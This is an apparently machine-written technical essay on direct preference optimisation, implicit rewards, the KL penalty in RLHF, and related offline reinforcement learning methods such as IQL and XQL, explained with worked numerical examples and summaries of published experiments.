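# Implicit rewards in direct preference optimisation and offline reinforcement learning, and how strongly to regularise

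## Preference training and the penalty for leaving a reference model

Preference training is a late stage in making a language model. Developers take pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they rejected, and adjust the model to favour answers like the preferred one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate model that scores answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a shorter method, DPO. It needs no separate scoring model because the language model's own probabilities, compared with those of a frozen reference copy, define a score called the implicit reward. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, names Zephyr, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models trained with DPO or a variant of it. Some methods in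 offline reinforcement learning, which learns from logs of past decisions, recover rewards in a similar way.

These methods usually have a coefficient that sets how strongly training regularises the model towards its reference. Many practitioners believe that strong regularisation keeps training stable. To judge that belief, we need to know what the regularisation is for, which is easiest to see in RLHF because the penalty is an explicit term in the objective.

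### From comparisons to scores

RLHF starts from a pretrained model, which can continue almost any kind of text. Developers first apply supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on good examples of the task, such as dialogue or summaries, to raise the probability of each example's tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes). They then usually use one copy of the fine-tuned model as the policy, π, which they continue to train, and keep another copy frozen as the reference policy, π_ref.

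The fine-tuned model then writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), whose pipeline later work followed, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues first asked labellers for marks from 1 to 10. They switched to comparisons because good labellers used the scale differently and their marks drifted as the model changed. Comparisons are noisy too. When the researchers themselves chose the best of four samples, they agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where chance would give 25%.

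Most methods turn such choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. In other words, the log-odds of the choice equal the difference in reward. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only differences count: add 10 to the reward of every answer to a prompt and the predicted choices stay the same. DPO relies on this freedom.

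An explicit reward model is a network that learns these rewards from data. Developers often build it by adding a last layer to the fine-tuned language model that outputs a single number. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) over the pairs, where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l is the rejected one. A pair has a loss of 0.05 if the network scores the preferred answer 3 points higher than the rejected one, and 3.05 if it scores it 3 points lower, so the network learns mostly from the pairs it ranks wrongly.

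### The penalised objective

With a reward model in hand, the last step trains the policy to

maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)),

where the average runs over prompts from a dataset and answers sampled from π. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives the objective in this form. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which *RL-finetuning LLMs from on- and off-policy data with a single algorithm* (2025) defines as the policy's average log-ratio:

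KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E over y from π of [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, A and B, and the reference gives each of them 50%. Training moves the policy to 90% for A and 10% for B. Then

KL = 0.9 ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

If response A has a reward of 1 and response B has a reward of 0, raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the average reward by 0.4. At β = 0.1, the penalty for leaving the reference model is only 0.037, so the change improves the objective. At β = 2, the penalty is 0.74, which exceeds the gain, so the objective is higher if the policy stays at the reference.

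The KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the same example gives 0.511 nats. The order used in RLHF weights each answer by the policy's probability of producing it. The penalty is therefore large when the policy produces answers to which the reference model assigns almost no probability, but it can be small when the policy stops producing an answer altogether.

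Real answers contain many tokens, so their KL divergences are larger. A policy that always gave the same answer, one the reference model gives once in 22,000 tries, would have a KL divergence of 10 nats from the reference. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 10 nats when they trained a model to write cheerful prose and 6 nats for vivid description.

In practice, the training program estimates the penalty from sampled answers instead of summing over every possible answer. At each token, it subtracts from the reward β times the difference between the two models' log-probabilities. The reward model's score is usually added at the final token. Ordinary training needs derivatives, which can't be passed back through the sampling of discrete tokens, so this step uses reinforcement learning, typically an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO).

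The coefficient β sets how heavily KL divergence from the reference model is penalised, but it doesn't cap that divergence. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β and different random seeds sometimes ended with quite different KL values. For some experiments they therefore adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per update, raising it when the KL exceeded a target and lowering it when the KL fell short.

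### What the penalty is for

A reward model learns from answers generated by the reference model, and it may be fairly accurate on those. On other answers it extrapolates, and a policy that maximises its score will favour answers that the reward model scores too highly. Rafailov and colleagues give this as the first reason for the penalty, which keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate.

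Another reason for the penalty is to preserve diversity. Without it, a policy maximises expected reward by always giving the top-scoring answer to each prompt. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) treats the penalised objective as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as evidence, and a distribution over answers, rather than a single answer, as the target.

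Ziegler and colleagues also tried leaving the penalty out. They trained a model to score highly on a classifier of positive and negative Amazon reviews, which stood in for human judges. In the samples they printed, the model continued three unrelated story openings with the same string, which included the words "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier rated this output 99.97% positive. Replacing the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability widely, gave more varied gibberish with about the same score. Evidently the model needed to be kept close to ordinary text, and encouraging variety was not enough. However, the experiment only compares a penalty with none, so it is not evidence that a larger penalty is better.

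The penalty also cannot correct bad labels, so a policy can stay close to its reference and still learn the wrong behaviour from them. In the same paper, models trained on 60,000 comparisons of summaries mostly copied sentences from the source. Labellers preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news articles. The paper suggests that labellers may have checked for copying as a quick way to check accuracy.

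### Text as a sequence of decisions

The later sections use some terms from reinforcement learning. An agent observes a state, chooses an action according to its policy, and receives a reward. Its aim is to maximise the expected sum of rewards (Murphy, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning*). For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action is the next token. The next state is always the current state with that token appended, whereas the same movement of a robot's arm can leave a cup in different places.

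The value function V(s) is the total reward that a policy can expect from state s onwards. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same expectation when the agent takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. The two are linked:

V(s) = E over a from π of [Q(s, a)],  Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)].

Here s′ is the next state and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. If the only reward is a score for the finished answer, and γ is 1, then the Q-value of a token is the average score of the answers the policy would produce by continuing from that token. One can estimate it by sampling many such answers and averaging their scores. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, instead updates Q(s, a) towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimated value of any next action.

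### Why a fixed dataset cannot correct the policy

Online training uses answers sampled from the current policy, while offline training uses a dataset collected beforehand. Suppose the policy drifts towards a kind of answer that no pair in the dataset contains. In online training, the policy writes such an answer, a judge marks it down, and training reverses the drift. In offline training, no one judges the new answers, so this correction doesn't happen. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, describes the offline learner's task as answering "what if" questions, because the learner has to act differently to beat the behaviour in the data, and the data cannot show how the different action would have turned out.

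*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) describes how Q-learning makes this worse. Estimates for rare actions are noisy, and taking the maximum picks out those that happen to be too high. An online agent tries the overrated action, gets less reward than expected and revises the estimate, but an offline agent never tries it, so the error remains and spreads to the estimates for earlier states.

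Small errors also compound. The tutorial illustrates this with an easier problem, in which the learner copies an expert and every label is correct. If the learner errs at a rate ε on states like those in the data, the best possible bound on its total mistakes over H steps grows as H²ε. If it can collect expert labels on the states it reaches itself, the bound grows only as Hε. For 100 steps and a 1% error rate, ignoring a constant, the bounds are 100 mistakes and one mistake. These are worst-case bounds for imitation, not measurements of preference training, but the same mechanism applies to text. One odd token puts the model in a context unlike any in its data, where another odd token is more likely.

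RLHF can fall between online and offline learning, because the policy writes fresh answers but the reward model that scores them may be trained only on old comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues tested whether fresh labels help and found that they made no difference on the two style tasks. For summaries, labellers preferred the model trained with fresh labels on 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles, according to the results table (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). With fresh labels, however, a bug in data collection, reward training or policy training could halt all three, and the team planned to collect labels in batches in future.

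Standard DPO is entirely offline. The answers it trains on often come from earlier or different models, which Lambert reports as a leading explanation for why DPO tends to perform slightly worse than online methods. Because DPO receives no new judgements during training to correct a policy that drifts, only its loss, its data and how it is tuned can limit the drift.

### Where the penalty came from

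The penalty is older than RLHF for language models. It comes from KL control, a branch of control theory that Todorov, Kappen, Rawlik and others developed between about 2007 and 2012, in which an agent seeks reward but is penalised for deviating from a prior policy. Jaques, Gu and colleagues applied it to a pretrained sequence generator in *Sequence Tutor* (2016; conference version 2017). They trained a small network on 30,000 songs, froze a copy as the prior, and rewarded a second copy for obeying rules of melody. The share of notes in overlong repetitions fell from 63% to almost nothing, and listeners preferred the new tunes. A version trained with the rules but no prior chose notes that were close to random by the standards of the original songs.

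Their coefficient c plays the same role as β. Raising it kept the melodies closer to the training songs, but the authors thought the tunes sounded better at a moderate 0.5. They also trained a generator of drug-like molecules, where the penalty did not fully prevent the outputs from getting worse. The share of valid molecules rose from 30% to 36%, but a standard score of drug-likeness fell from 0.68 to 0.42 because the model began producing simple, carbon-heavy molecules. Carbon was very likely under the prior, so the penalty did little to discourage them.

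The 2019 dialogue study by Jaques and colleagues brought KL control to offline training, using a fixed batch of 14,232 exchanges between people and more than 40 chatbots. Plain Q-learning produced a bot that asked a question every turn and filled each reply to the maximum of 30 tokens, since both habits earned reward. People who chatted with the bots rated them on five seven-point scales. The plain version scored a total of 11.9 out of 35, and the best version with a KL penalty scored 14.7. The bots trained with reinforcement learning drew warmer reactions from users than the pretrained model they started from, but did not earn better quality ratings. The study therefore supports the penalty as a way to prevent a collapse, not as a way to improve quality over the pretrained model. Ziegler and colleagues took their KL term from these two papers, and RLHF and DPO later adopted it from their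 work.

### Other things called "implicit"

In the dialogue study's title, "implicit" refers to signs of approval that users gave without being asked, such as cheerful wording, laughter or a longer conversation. This meaning is unrelated to DPO's implicit reward.

Implicit Q-Learning (IQL), a widely used offline method, uses "implicit" in a different sense from DPO, and the two are easy to confuse. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) assumes that the dataset already contains a reward for every step, and makes the maximisation over actions implicit. Ordinary Q-learning maximises over all next actions, including ones that never appear in the data. IQL instead fits V(s) to the Q-values of actions in the dataset, using a squared error that weights underestimates and overestimates differently. When the weighting parameter τ is 0.9, an underestimate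 counts nine times as much as an overestimate. If the data shows two actions equally often, with Q-values of 0 and 1, an ordinary squared error gives V = 0.5 and this one gives V = 0.9. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the highest Q-value among the actions in the data, and IQL never has to evaluate an unseen action.

IQL then trains a policy to imitate the dataset's actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))). This β is an inverse temperature and works the opposite way to the β of RLHF and DPO. Raising it moves the policy from near-plain imitation towards the actions with the highest Q-values, so someone used to language models who raises it for safety will weaken the regularisation.

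## How DPO reads a reward from a language model

The policy that maximises RLHF's penalised objective has a known formula in terms of the reward. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by inverting this formula to find the reward for which a given policy is optimal.

This derivation uses one example throughout, a prompt with three possible answers, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and their true rewards are 1, 0 and −1.

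### The best policy for a known reward

For a given reward r, the best policy is

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),  where Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β).

Each answer's probability is proportional to its reference probability times a factor that depends exponentially on its reward. Dividing by the partition function Z makes the probabilities add to one.

Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization with Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, give a short proof. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective, and the reference terms cancel:

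E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z does not depend on π, so the policy affects only the last term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The only maximum is therefore at π = π*. The proof assumes that Z is finite and that the policies and the reference give positive probability to the same answers.

At β = 1 the three answers have weights of 0.5e = 1.359, 0.3 and 0.2/e = 0.074, which add to Z = 1.733. Dividing by Z gives probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042. The average reward rises from 0.3 to 0.742, and the KL divergence from the reference model is 0.192 nats. The objective is therefore 0.742 − 0.192 = 0.550, which equals log 1.733, as expected from the proof. At β = 0.1 an extra point of reward multiplies an answer's odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, compared with 2.7 at β = 1, and nearly all the probability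 goes to A.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Optimum, β = 1 | Log-ratio, β = 1 | Optimum, β = 0.1 | Log-ratio, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.450 | 0.99997 | 0.693 |
| B | 0 | 0.3 | 0.173 | −0.550 | 0.00003 | −9.307 |
| C | −1 | 0.2 | 0.042 | −1.550 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | −19.307 |

With three answers, Z is quick to compute. But a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible answers of 100 tokens, which is too many to sum over. RLHF therefore has to approach the best policy by reinforcement learning, even though the formula for that policy is known.

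### From the policy back to the reward

The line that served in the proof is also the inversion that DPO needs:

r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

For A at β = 1 this gives 0.450 + 0.550 = 1, the true reward. The formula still contains Z, but Z is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it drops out when one reward is subtracted from another:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x)/π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x)/π_ref(y₂|x)].

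In the table, the log-ratios of A and B at β = 1 differ by 0.450 + 0.550 = 1. At β = 0.1 they differ by 10, and multiplying by β gives 1 again. The two policies would behave very differently, but they encode the same reward differences.

The Bradley–Terry model depends only on these differences in reward, so the best policy and the reference together predict how people will choose. Here they predict that people will prefer A to B 73% of the time and A to C 88% of the time.

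### The loss and its gradient

In practice the best policy is unknown and the choices are known. DPO therefore puts a trainable policy π in place of π* and adjusts it until it predicts the recorded choices. For a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the margin is

Δ = log [π(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − log [π(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)],

and training minimises

L = −E[log σ(βΔ)].

This is the loss for an explicit reward model, with the network's score replaced by the implicit reward, β log [π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It contains no KL term. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes the KL constraint as entering implicitly, through the reference model. Computing the loss for a pair requires four log-probabilities, one for each answer under each model, summed over the answer's tokens. Training usually starts with π equal to π_ref, which makes every margin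 zero and the loss log 2, or 0.693, so a first loss far from that value suggests a bug.

The gradient of the loss is

∇L = −β E[σ(−βΔ) (∇ log π(y_w|x) − ∇ log π(y_l|x))].

A step against this gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−βΔ) weights each pair by the probability that the current implicit reward assigns to the wrong choice. Every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. The weight falls to 0.05 when the preferred answer leads by 3 points of implicit reward and rises to 0.95 when it trails by 3. β also multiplies the whole gradient, so it affects the size of each update as well as the optimum. The gradient in the original paper's main text is the one to check code against, because the appendix prints the weight with its sign reversed.

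Rafailov and colleagues found that training without the weight can cause the language model to degenerate. A likely reason is that the log-probability of a rejected answer has no lower limit, so training on an unweighted loss can keep lowering it long after the pair is in the right order.

The weight also explains where training stops. In the example, 73.1% of labels on the pair A and B favour A, and 26.9% favour B. At the optimum, each label for A has weight 0.269 and each label for B has weight 0.731. Multiplying each weight by its share of labels gives a total push of 0.731 × 0.269 in each direction, so the two cancel. The average loss on the pair is then 0.58. If every label favoured A, nothing would oppose the push and the margin would grow without limit, which is one way training degrades when the constraint is weak.

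DPO also works with rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry, assumes that a person ranks several answers by picking the best, then the best of the rest, and so on. The probability of each pick is proportional to exp r, and Z cancels at every pick. However, a ranking carries different information from the pairs it contains. Yamashita and colleagues give the example of one answer that beats two others. If all three have equal scores, the model gives this outcome a probability of 1/3, but multiplying the two pairwise probabilities gives 1/4. Splitting rankings into pairs and training on each pair separately therefore treats linked comparisons as independent.

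### What Theorem 1 guarantees

DPO cannot recover a reward exactly, because choices depend only on differences in reward. Adding 10 points to every answer to a prompt leaves those differences unchanged. It also leaves the best policy unchanged, because the factor exp(10/β) cancels from the numerator and denominator of the policy's formula. Rafailov and colleagues call two rewards equivalent when the difference between them depends only on the prompt.

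By their Theorem 1, if β is positive and the reference model gives every answer a positive probability, every class of equivalent rewards contains a reward of the form β log(π/π_ref) for some policy π. A further proposition shows that each class contains only one such reward, which can be found by subtracting β log Z from any reward in the class. In the example at β = 1, the rewards (1, 0, −1) and (11, 10, 9) both become (0.450, −0.550, −1.550).

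An answer therefore has an implicit reward of zero, whatever its quality, when the trained model gives it the same probability as the reference model does. It also follows that implicit rewards cannot be used to compare the quality of answers to different prompts.

The correspondence also holds in the other direction. If we treat any language model's implicit reward as the true one, Z is exactly 1 and the formula for the best policy returns the model itself, whether or not the model was trained on preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) uses this fact to analyse DPO policies as optima of their own implicit rewards. The DPO paper's subtitle, "Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model", is therefore true of every language model by construction. Preference training adds some agreement between that reward and people's choices.

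"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" says that DPO's form of the reward loses no generality. The theorem supports this claim in the narrow sense that, for any reward, some probability distribution can represent it, up to a shift for each prompt. The theorem does not show that a particular network can produce that distribution, or that a particular dataset is enough to find it.

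The theorem requires the reference model to give every answer a nonzero probability. Language models meet this condition, at least formally, because a softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero. If the reference gave an answer zero probability, the optimal policy would too, however good the answer was, so the answer's reward could not be recovered from the policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly proves that methods that infer a reward from behaviour cannot identify rewards on events that the optimal policy never reaches.

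The dataset matters because a labelled pair enters the loss only through the difference between its two implicit rewards, as *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes. Suppose people compare A with B many times but never see C. Minimising the loss then fixes A's probability at 4.53 times B's but does not constrain C's. A policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.784, 0.173 and 0.042 reaches the lowest possible loss, and so does one that gives them 0.082, 0.018 and 0.9, even though it almost always produces the worst answer. The RLHF objective would easily distinguish these two policies if the reward model scored C correctly.

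### When the best policy prefers the rejected answer

Under this formula, the best policy can favour an answer with a lower reward, which can look like a mistake. If we reverse the rewards in the example, so that C has 1 and A has −1, and set β to 10, the best policy gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227. A is still the most likely answer, although people would choose C over A 88% of the time.

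In *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat such cases as violations of a hidden assumption that the best policy ranks every pair as people do. They argue that DPO and RLHF optimise the same objective only if this assumption holds. They are right that the DPO loss can fall while the model still prefers rejected answers, so a positive margin does not show that the model's preference has changed.

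However, their conclusion about equivalence does not follow. The inversion formula holds whichever answer the best policy favours, and they derive it without the extra assumption. RLHF with the true reward would also end at 0.465, 0.308 and 0.227, since that is the optimum of its objective. The problem arises because both methods hold the policy close to a poor reference when β is large.

### When the policy cannot express the reward

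The derivation also assumes a policy that can assign any set of probabilities to the possible answers, which theorists call a tabular policy. A real model has far fewer parameters than there are possible answers, so changing one answer's probability changes others. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows that DPO then finds the reward that best fits people's choices among those the policy can express. Pairs that occur more often in the dataset count for more in that fit.

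They give a small example where this goes badly. Three answers have rewards of 3, 2 and 1, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. The trained policy has a single parameter, and moving it to make the middle answer more likely necessarily makes the best one less likely. Nearly all the comparisons are between the middle answer and the worst, so DPO raises the probability of the middle answer to fit them. If β is 1 and the other comparisons are too few to matter, the probability of the best answer falls from 33% to 9% and the average reward falls from 2 to about 1.85. This happens even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. A separate reward model with unlimited data would learn all three rewards, even if only a small share of the comparisons included the best answer, and RLHF would then move the parameter the other way.

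Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each training answer, so that the fit no longer depends only on what the policy can express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject exam. The starting model scored 25.4%, the DPO model 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. The experiment does not isolate the cause of this gain, because the added numbers could also help by absorbing noisy labels.

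RLHF is not always the safer choice, because its reward model can be the weak part. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods under exact optimisation:

| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Policy can express the optimum | Equal | DPO at least as good |
| Policy cannot | RLHF at least as good | Depends on the case |

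Their example of a limited reward model is a 2022 system in which a 6-billion-parameter model guided a 175-billion-parameter policy.

With limited data, DPO can have a larger error than a separate reward model, even when both models are flexible enough. Shi and colleagues construct a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, DPO's error is at least of order d/n, while a reward model designed to pick out a few important features can reduce the error to about (k log d)/n. If 5 of 1,000 features matter, these errors are 1,000/n and 35/n, ignoring constants. Because the task is a constructed linear problem, the result supports the claim that a gap can exist but does not estimate its size in language models.

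### Reading the reward token by token

So far we have treated a whole answer as one action. But a language model picks one token at a time, so the log-ratio of an answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) works out what each term means.

At each state s, choosing a token is a small version of the three-answer problem. The worth of token a is its immediate reward plus the value of the state s′ that it leads to. Applying the formula for the best policy to this choice gives

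π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s)]/β),

V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp([r(s, a) + V(s′)]/β),

with V equal to zero once the answer is complete. This V is a soft value function. It takes a smoothed maximum over tokens, because the KL penalty makes it costly to put all the probability on the best one. Taking logarithms of the first equation gives

β log [π*(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V(s′) − V(s).

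The right-hand side is the token's advantage, the amount by which the value of choosing it exceeds the value of the state before the choice. So β times a token's log-ratio is its advantage under the best policy.

Suppose answer A is "yes", B is "no thanks" and C is "no way", each word is one token, and the only reward comes at the end. We ignore the marker that ends an answer. At β = 1, the value is 0.550 at the start and −0.291 after "no".

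| Token | Reference | Optimum | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 0.5 | 0.784 | 0.450 |
| no | 0.5 | 0.216 | −0.841 |
| thanks (after "no") | 0.6 | 0.803 | 0.291 |
| way (after "no") | 0.4 | 0.197 | −0.709 |

"No" has a negative log-ratio before any reward is given because it leads to worse answers. "Thanks" has a positive log-ratio, even though "no thanks" gets zero reward, because it is the better way to finish an answer that starts with "no". The log-ratios of the two tokens in B add up to −0.550, the log-ratio of the whole answer in the earlier table.

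In the sum over tokens, V(s′) for one token is V(s) for the next, so all the values cancel except the one at the start. That value is β log Z and, as before, drops out when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The result is the DPO loss. The values cancel only if the current state and the chosen token determine the next state, which is true of text but not of most settings in offline reinforcement learning.

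#### Logits as a Q-function

Language models compute probabilities by applying a softmax to raw scores called logits. If Q(s, a) is defined as r(s, a) + β log π_ref(a|s) + V(s′), which counts the reference term as part of the reward, the best policy is a softmax of Q/β. β times a model's logits can therefore serve as its Q-function. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward. They also prove a one-to-one correspondence between rewards and these Q-functions, working backwards from the last token, where no future value remains. Earlier proofs needed a discount factor below 1, but this one doesn't because a growing answer never returns to an earlier state.

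A single logit still cannot be read as a value. Adding 5 to every logit at a state leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes Q, and therefore the reward that Q implies. Only the differences between logits at the same state are informative. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) uses only these differences. It shows that the logits and Q-values of an optimal policy deviate from their averages by the same amounts, so either gives the correct advantages.

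*Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) extends the implicit-reward interpretation to supervised fine-tuning, where the reward is again determined only up to an unknown amount for each state. It suggests computing a state's value from the logits by a log-sum-exp, the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials. That estimate would contain the same unknown amount, so it can be only as good as the method used to fix that amount. The approach is attractive because it takes little computation. *ShiQ* (2025) points out that the normalising sum for one token is easy to compute because it runs over a single vocabulary, unlike the sum over whole answers.

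#### Why the original token rewards are lost

Labels judge whole answers, and many different token rewards give the same totals. In the example, one could pay 5 points for "no" and take 5 points away from whichever token follows. Every answer would earn what it did before, and the best policy would not change. In general, one can choose any function Φ of the state that is zero at the end of an answer and replace r(s, a) with

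r(s, a) + Φ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is called potential-based shaping. It changes an answer's total reward only by −Φ at the prompt, which cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. The token log-ratios are a shaped version of the true reward, with V as the potential. A token's log-ratio therefore shows how good a choice the token was given what could follow, not how much reward the labeller attached to it.

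The same limit applies in other fields. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, shows that economists inferring preferences from choices and computer scientists inferring rewards from an expert's behaviour use the same softmax model under different names. In both cases, behaviour alone determines the reward only up to shaping. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds that the logarithm of the observed policy is always one of the rewards that would explain that policy.

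#### Evidence for the token-level reading

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues examined whether a trained model's token rewards make sense. They used Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, trained with DPO on summaries of Reddit posts. The writer of one post had been offered an entry-level job at $38,000. When the researchers changed a correct summary to say $250,000 and a management position, the implicit reward changed mainly at the tokens that were now false. They print only a few examples and describe the finding as qualitative. It suggests that a model can learn something about individual words from labels on whole summaries, but it doesn't show how reliably this happens.

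Because the values cancel, searching for the continuation with the highest reward and future value should be the same as searching for the one most probable under the best policy. Beam search does the latter by keeping several of the most probable partial answers at each step. In a test of this prediction, five beams raised the win rate by 10 to 15% over one beam. With more beams, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The theory equates the two searches only for the reward that the model has learned, so the decline is consistent with a learned reward that differs from the judge's preferences.

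### The original experiments

In 2023, Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to 6 billion parameters. They used a default β of 0.1, a batch size of 64 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but raised β to 0.5 for summaries.

In the most controlled test, the researchers trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and used the classifier to label all six pairs per opening. They did 22 training runs across several methods, using β values of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 for DPO and KL targets of 3, 6, 9 and 12 nats for PPO. Every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference model.

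DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of KL, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. The two methods share an objective, and this version of PPO had no reward-model error, so it must have scored lower because it optimised the objective less well. The result is evidence that DPO optimises better than the PPO implementations of the time on an easy task with a known reward, but not that it learns more from imperfect human labels.

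The team used human preferences to train GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarise Reddit posts, then asked GPT-4 to compare its summaries with ones written by people. At temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely token, DPO won about 61% of the comparisons and PPO about 57%. PPO got much worse at higher temperatures, but DPO did not. The team had barely tuned β, so DPO might have done better with more tuning.

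The result depends on the judge. In a direct comparison of the two methods, people preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 54% of the time when its prompt asked for a concise summary, but only 47% of the time when it did not. Rewording the judge's prompt therefore reversed the winner, and the 7-point swing was larger than the gap between 61% and 57%.

On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons with the human-written summaries and PPO won 26%. The last test, on single-turn dialogue, used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. DPO roughly matched a computationally demanding method that samples 128 answers and keeps the one a reward model scores highest. The team could not get a publicly available PPO model to beat the untrained base model on this task, so the dialogue test had no working PPO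 baseline.

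## How offline reinforcement learning recovers rewards from value functions and policies

DPO can compute a reward from two models' probabilities because both answers in a pair start from the same prompt, so the values of the states along the way cancel. These values rarely cancel in robotics, because people compare short clips of movement that may begin in different places, and the same motor command can lead to different outcomes. Inverse Preference Learning (IPL) therefore keeps a value function and computes the reward from it. Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) instead changes the assumption about what people judge, so that it needs only the policy's probabilities.

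### The soft value of a state

The starting point is a form of offline reinforcement learning that penalises the policy for departing from μ, the reference policy that generated the data. Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023), in *Extreme Q-Learning*, use this objective, with β where we write α:

maximise E_π [Σ_t γ^t (r(s_t, a_t) − α log [π(a_t|s_t)/μ(a_t|s_t)])].

This is the RLHF objective with the penalty charged at every step. The best total a policy can expect from a state, after paying the penalties, is the soft value

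V(s) = α log E over a from μ of [exp(Q(s, a)/α)],

and the best policy is

π*(a|s) = μ(a|s) exp([Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α).

Suppose the data contain two actions equally often, with Q-values of 2 and 0. The soft value then depends on α as follows.

| α | Probability of the better action | Average Q | KL penalty | Soft value V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 1 | 2.00 | 0.07 | 1.93 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 1.76 | 0.33 | 1.43 |
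| 10 | 0.550 | 1.10 | 0.05 | 1.05 |

V approaches 2, the higher of the two Q-values, as α falls towards zero, and approaches 1, their average under μ, as α grows. When α is small, V is therefore close to the state's value if the agent takes the best action in the data. When α is large, it is close to the value if the agent chooses actions as often as they appear in the data.

With two actions the formula is easy to evaluate, but a robot arm has infinitely many. The method in *Extreme Q-Learning*, called XQL, finds V by regression instead. It adjusts V to minimise

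E over a from μ of [e^z − z − 1],  where z = [Q(s, a) − V(s)]/α.

The derivative with respect to V is zero when the average of e^z is 1, and rearranging this gives the soft value. *Stabilizing Extreme Q-learning by Maclaurin Expansion* (2024) explains that the regression needs no samples from the current policy, so XQL, like IQL, never has to evaluate an unseen action.

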